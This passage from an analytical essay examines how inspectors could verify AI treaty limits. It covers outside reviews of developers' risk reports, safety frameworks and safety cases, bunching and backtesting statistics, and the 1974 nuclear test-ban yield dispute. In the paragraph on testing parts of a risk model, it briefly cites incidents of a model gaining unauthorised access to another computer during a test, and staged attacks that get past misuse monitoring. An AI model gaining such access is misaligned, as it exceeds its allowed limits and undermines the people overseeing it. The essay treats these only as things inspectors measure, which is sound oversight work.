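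The inspectors would at least need the right METR has to disclose that a company redacted something and whether the redaction mattered to their conclusions. They would also need more control over their own text than METR has usually had. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of both the February report and the misalignment section of the August one. Anthropic could also edit the summary of METR's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR (2026) approved the final wording. METR did not intend those tests to verify compliance with any threshold.

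Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews that METR published, but it didn't. It had also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a whole review. A treaty could go further and let an independent panel, instead of the company, decide which redactions are justified.

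### Company frameworks without a stated limit

A reviewer also needs to know what level of risk the company is promising not to exceed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI in December 2025, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. Their frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, which gives outsiders no number to check.

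Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from sensible adaptation unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic's revised cyber threshold raised the same difficulty. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company's policy changes as necessary for flexibility. That may justify changing a policy, but the company can still explain each change. Anthropic's August 2026 report does include a section on recent changes, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

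The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also involve subjective judgement, and SaferAI drew its standard from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped with the scoring. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%. Immature science can't explain all of the gap, since competitors had already made many of the missing commitments.

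### OpenAI's safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI described a more structured approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument might be that a model can't cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

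These reviews are part of OpenAI's own procedure. In Britain's nuclear industry, operators also write safety cases, but a government regulator assesses them and can refuse permission. A treaty body would need a similar power and access to the evidence behind each case, because otherwise it would know only that the company had followed its own process.

A good safety case could expose the weakness that METR found in October, because the company would have to state how much of its argument depended on the model's limited capabilities. The parties could then require a new case whenever those capabilities improved. But the company would still choose which dangers to discuss and which evidence to include, just as it chooses the scenarios in a risk estimate.

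Cotra doubts that outsiders should concentrate on verifying companies' claims yet, because she thinks the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators develop their own hypotheses about the risk and gather new evidence. METR's view of the February report supports her argument, since METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence that the company had not provided.

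## Which kind of gaming is easier to detect

To catch a developer gaming a limit, an inspector has to see what it did, tell this apart from honest behaviour, show that it broke the rule, and do all this before the harm happens. Past enforcers have failed at different steps. Anyone could read the specifications of Nvidia's A800 chip, but selling it to China broke no rule. Governments knew that Japan was killing whales in the Antarctic, but it took 27 years to get a judgment against its whaling programme. German supervisors approved banks' risk models one at a time and didn't notice that the estimates were too low.

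Gaming by definition complies with a rule's wording or number, so an inspector can show a violation only if the treaty also contains a broader standard that a court can apply. The International Court of Justice applied such a standard when it asked whether Japan's whale catch was reasonable for its stated research.

### Looking for a cluster below the line

When an obligation starts at a fixed number, statisticians can look for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of that number. Economists have studied bunching closely in France, where many employment laws apply once a company has 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council (an elected body representing the staff), form a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers, among other duties.

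In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) looked for bunching in the tax records of about 200,000 manufacturing firms. They first had to work out how many firms of each size there would be without these laws. In most countries the number of firms with *n* employees falls smoothly as *n* rises, roughly in proportion to *n*^(−β), a pattern called a power law. If β were 2, there would be only 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

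The number of French firms fell much more sharply at 50 employees. There were more firms than expected with about 46 to 49 employees, too few just above the threshold, and somewhat fewer than expected at every larger size. From this, Garicano and his co-authors calculated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The method depends on accurate data. When they roughly tripled the error in recorded employee numbers in their model, the effect of the laws almost disappeared from the graph.

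Many of the firms clustered at 49 employees may have had more. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recounted staff from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, the spike at 49 disappeared. Employers must file payroll records for each worker and face heavy fines for errors, whereas a false headcount on the tax form costs them nothing. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

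A false headcount was useful because other people relied on it. The legally relevant number is hard to calculate and unpublished, so a trade union looking for firms without a works council could see only the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared number passed 49. In a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) conclude that the threshold may have had little effect on firms' growth. The two teams still disagree about the payroll data, because Garicano and colleagues also saw a drop at 50 in those data, though a fainter one, and got similar cost estimates from them.

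A bunching test can't distinguish a firm that legally stops hiring at 49 employees from one that employs 55, declares 49 and has no works council, and so is probably breaking the law. Both add to the same spike at 49. Economists could tell them apart only because France had a second set of records that was harder to falsify. Inspectors checking a compute cap would likewise want chip logs or electricity bills to compare with the developer's declared total.

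### Risk estimates just under a ceiling

Risk estimates could bunch too. If the ceiling were one in 10,000 a year and developers kept submitting estimates of 0.9 in 10,000, an inspector would have reason to be suspicious. But there are only a few frontier developers. If five of them submitted honest estimates close to the ceiling, and each estimate was equally likely to fall on either side, all five would fall below it 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If one fell above, the evidence of shading would be much weaker, because at least four out of five would fall below by chance 19% of the time. If shading raised the share below the ceiling from 50% to 70%, inspectors would need nearly 40 estimates for an 80% chance of detecting it.

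Even five out of five would prove little, because the assumption of equal odds is probably wrong. A developer whose estimate comes out at 1.1 in 10,000 may cancel the release and never publish the figure, or it may add a safeguard and recalculate, which is what the ceiling is meant to encourage. The inspector therefore sees only estimates below the ceiling, even if every developer is honest. A developer that changes an assumption just to lower its estimate would submit the same kind of figure.

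A treaty could require developers to register each risk calculation in advance and keep every result. An inspector could then check whether an estimate fell because of a new safeguard or a new assumption. A developer could still try out assumptions privately before registering anything, so inspectors would also need access to internal files and to employees willing to talk.

### Waiting to see whether the estimate was right

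Regulators can also backtest estimates by checking past probabilities against what then happened. This exposed shading at banks because borrowers default every year and trading desks report a profit or loss every day. Catastrophes are much too rare for this method to work.

Suppose a developer claims that its system has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* system-years (one system in use for one year) is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 10,000, this chance falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 30,000. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would therefore take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years with 50 systems in use. The calculation assumes that the systems stay the same and fail independently, but developers keep replacing their models, and copies of one model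 share its flaws.

It is also hard to show that an estimate is much too low. If the true risk were one in 100 a year, a hundred times the ceiling, ten years of use would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of revealing it, and only by causing a catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would give inspectors almost no evidence about the true risk. Someone who initially thought one in 100 and one in 10,000 equally likely would end the decade only 52% confident in the lower figure. With 50 such systems in use, the chance of a catastrophe within two years would be 63%, so the error would probably be revealed sooner, but still too late to serve as a warning.

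Inspectors can do better by testing parts of the risk model. If a developer assumes that its monitoring misses 20% of misuse, inspectors can stage 100 attacks and expect about 20 to get through, give or take four. If 40 get through, the test has shown that the assumption is wrong without anyone being hurt. Inspectors could also ask developers to predict how often smaller incidents will happen, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to another computer during a test. A developer that predicts two a year and then has nine has almost certainly underestimated the rate, since a true average of two would produce nine or more only about once in 4,000 years.

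These checks don't cover scenarios the developer left out, or safeguards that fail together only against an unusually skilled attacker. The link between minor incidents and catastrophes is also an assumption, so a developer could predict minor incidents well and still be badly wrong about the risk the ceiling is meant to limit.

Inspectors can check a limit on a measured quantity without the wait, because they are checking something that has already happened. But they may still have to estimate that quantity, and governments can argue about the estimate for years.

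### The dispute over the 150-kiloton line

On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense would not accept less. Experts thought they could monitor any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.

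The limit took effect in 1976, and until then both countries were free to test larger warheads. The US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it. Since designers can't predict the yield of a new bomb exactly, the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, an allowance officials called the "whoops" clause.

The United States monitored Soviet tests with seismic stations outside the country. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, it was easy to detect an explosion of this size and identify it as nuclear, but estimating its yield was "remarkably contentious". Analysts first averaged the strength of the seismic waves at many stations to get a magnitude, *M*. They then converted this into a yield, *q*, in kilotons, with the formula

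*M* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *q* + *b*

*A* and *B* came from explosions of known yield, and *b* corrected for the rock at the test site.

The American formula was based on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked larger than an equal American one. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for its own 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

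The correction greatly changed the yield estimates. The real values of *A* and *B* were secret, but suppose that *B* was 0.75 and the correct value of *b* for Kazakhstan was 0.35. Analysts who ignored *b* would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal 150-kiloton test would look like 440 kilotons. With half the correction, it would still look like about 260 kilotons.

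In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet test yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government denied the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, tests near the limit were more likely to look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

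The accusers thought the 1977 correction had been too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that the Carter White House ordered a new method that in effect halved the yield estimates, and that Soviet yields then nearly doubled within a year. Its best argument compares Soviet tests with one another. Waves from the same site pass through the same rock, so any error in the correction cancels out. If the later tests were about twice as large as the earlier ones, either the later ones were around 300 kilotons or the earlier ones were around 75. The Heritage Foundation found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union had tested at half the legal limit for almost three years.

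That comparison is good evidence that yields rose, but it doesn't show how large they were at first. The Soviet Union may not have needed large tests early on, since it had almost two years to test big warheads before the limit took effect. Still, *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, also judged remote seismic estimates too inaccurate for effective verification.

Many seismologists disagreed with the accusations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed them on a failure to account properly for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many exceeded the limit. If a country tests right up to the limit, measurement error will put some of its readings above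 it. Seismologists also used surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, to calculate that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all bunched close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country using everything the treaty allowed.

These sources are not all independent. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet Union, and its statistical study also found the tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. On balance, the evidence supports those who doubted the accusations.

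### Random error and a wrong correction

The accusers also exploited the size of the measurement error. The official uncertainty was a factor of two, and Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than a one-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or below. Since a country couldn't control the random error in each measurement, it would have had less than a one-in-64,000 chance of hiding three such tests.

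A wrong correction for geology is different. It pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over more tests doesn't remove it. Calibrating the site with explosions of known yield can correct it. Under the treaty, the two countries were supposed to exchange such data after ratification. The United States put off ratification, partly because senators doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately, so it went without data that could have reduced the doubt. The exchange didn't take place until 1988. The Heritage Foundation had objected that the Soviet Union could supply false yields, which was a fair point, because the original treaty had no independent check on them.

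The Reagan administration wanted to measure the explosions on site. Technicians would lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In 1988 Soviet scientists watched the Americans demonstrate this method on a test in Nevada. Two cables reportedly gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit, but the State Department declared that the test had complied. Soviet seismic measurements, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, gave a yield of 140 kilotons.

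The State Department was probably right. The claimed uncertainty of the cable method was a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could easily give a reading of 163. But the US government had spent years citing high readings of Soviet tests as evidence of likely violations.

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped repeating the charge and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of the joint experiments led to ratification on 11 December 1990. The new verification rules included seismic monitoring and on-site measurement.

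Inspectors enforcing a compute cap could face a similar argument. Suppose they know that a developer ran 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days under a cap of 10²⁴ operations. At their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training runs use only part of that capacity, so the inspectors have to estimate the fraction. The developer complied if it used 30% (0.78 × 10²⁴ operations) but exceeded the cap if it used 50% (1.3 × 10²⁴).

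Inspectors could settle the question using the developer's records, if they can see and trust them. They could also calibrate their estimate by running a known workload on the same chips. Nobody can calibrate a risk estimate this way, because that would require catastrophes of known probability.

The parties would also have to decide how far above the limit a reading must be to count as a breach. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, an enforcer that waited for a reading of 195 kilotons would wrongly accuse a country testing at exactly 150 about 2.5% of the time, but would fail to accuse a country testing at 195 half the time. If the parties agree on this margin before anyone tests, neither side can choose it to suit a particular accusation.

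### States as inspectors

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the American institutions responsible for judging whether test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits. By presenting seismic monitoring as hopeless, officials could delay a complete test ban, which would have depended on it. A former Defense Department official wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw the cable method's limitations as virtues. The method required advance preparation at a known site, so it was useless for catching secret tests, and discussing it took time away from work on a complete ban.

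An inspector may want to find a violation. A government that already wants to leave an AI treaty could use a disputed reading as its excuse. Other governments may instead want to protect their own companies, because they benefit from the companies' taxes and may want their models for their armed forces. They could refuse to admit inspectors, adopt a developer's narrow reading of a prohibition, or certify an optimistic risk estimate as their own.

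Foreign inspectors would depend on the host government more than the seismologists did. An underground explosion sends waves around the world whether or not the country responsible cooperates. A large data centre may be visible from space and use a lot of electricity, but inspectors couldn't tell from either what it is training or how many operations a particular run has used.

A host government would have to work harder to protect a developer under a limit on a measured quantity, such as training compute, than under a limit on estimated risk. Suppose the compute limit is 10²⁴ operations, and the host reports that a training run used 0.9 × 10²⁴ while a rival government says it used 1.1 × 10²⁴. The host could end the dispute by opening the logs, and if it refused, everyone would see the refusal. Now suppose the limit is a risk of one in 10,000 a year, and the host puts a model's risk at one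 in 50,000 while the rival puts it at one in 2,000. Without obstructing anyone, the host could hand over its entire risk model, answer every question and still defend its figure.

Ease of detection matters because other countries may have few ways to enforce a treaty. Finke assumes that the parties can't shut down one another's AI infrastructure, in which case a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Other governments are more likely to blame a state for hiding chip records than for taking one side in a technical argument about probabilities.

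The treaty could reduce bias by requiring inspectors to use the same method on every country's developers and publish all the readings together. Comparing American and Soviet tests helped because, under the same method, both countries looked like occasional violators. For risk estimates, a panel could apply each government's assumptions to every developer. A government that used harsh assumptions against its rival would then see what they implied for its own companies. It could still choose assumptions that affected only the rival, so an independent body would be better placed to set them.

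### Lines are easier to check, but estimates leave a record

Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. A limit on a measurable quantity suits both aims, because inspectors can measure the quantity more accurately with better access. They can also check it during training, before anyone uses the model.

But this advantage mainly helps inspectors catch a developer that exceeds the limit, which is a violation rather than gaming. If a developer stays below a compute cap but gets the capability some other way, inspectors would have to test the finished model to notice, and they could act only if the treaty had a second limit.

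A risk estimate gives reviewers more to examine than compliance with a prohibition does, provided that the developer submits the whole risk model and not just the final figure. Reviewers can then replace a favourable assumption, rerun the calculation and see whether the developer still passes. A developer that stops at 99% of a compute cap doesn't have to leave a comparable record of its reasons. Having a written record let METR criticise the wording of individual questions in the survey of Anthropic's employees.

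Reviewers can learn more from a written risk model than from a count of operations, but they can prove less with it, because finding the decisive assumption does not show that it is wrong. For example, a reviewer can see that the $100 billion baseline for cybercrime determines the result and still be unable to rule that baseline out. Reviewers also cannot rerun a scenario that isn't in the model.

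Finke describes a related trade-off in the conditions for relaxing a treaty. Conditions that reflect the true risk tend to be harder to verify, and he would generally give accuracy more weight. That makes sense for deciding when a danger has passed, but verifiability deserves more weight when a government is shielding its own developer, because an accurate limit does little good if nobody can show that the developer has exceeded it.

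Salami tactics proceed in small steps that take time, so inspectors who keep a running count have a chance to intervene. But honest engineers also improve their systems a little at a time, so gradual change alone doesn't show that a developer is gaming the limit. A developer using a definitional loophole usually has to defend its reading of the definition if someone challenges it, but nobody can challenge conduct that stays hidden inside the company.

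A clear breach of a measured limit is therefore the easiest to detect. Staying just below the limit is also easy to see, but it is lawful. A shaded risk estimate may make the risk ceiling ineffective without anyone being able to show that the estimate is too low. The table assumes that inspectors have good access to records.

| Kind of gaming | Can inspectors see the conduct? | Can they tell it from honest behaviour? | Can they show that it breaks the rule? | Can they catch it before harm? |
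|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salami tactics | Yes, against a fixed baseline | Rarely, because honest progress also comes in small steps | Only if the treaty limits the total change | Often, if someone keeps count from the start |
| Definitional loopholes | Usually, though internal use is easier to hide | Sometimes, by comparing the conduct with its stated purpose | Yes, if a court can apply a broader standard | Mainly if developers need a ruling in advance |
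| Staying just below a measured line | Yes, if they can measure the quantity accurately | Rarely, because honest developers also stop below it | No, unless another limit covers the substitute | Only if they also test capabilities |
| Shading a risk estimate | Partly: they can see written assumptions but may miss omitted scenarios | Rarely from one estimate, sometimes from many | Only if the treaty prescribes the disputed assumptions | Sometimes, by testing assumptions before release, but not by backtesting catastrophes |
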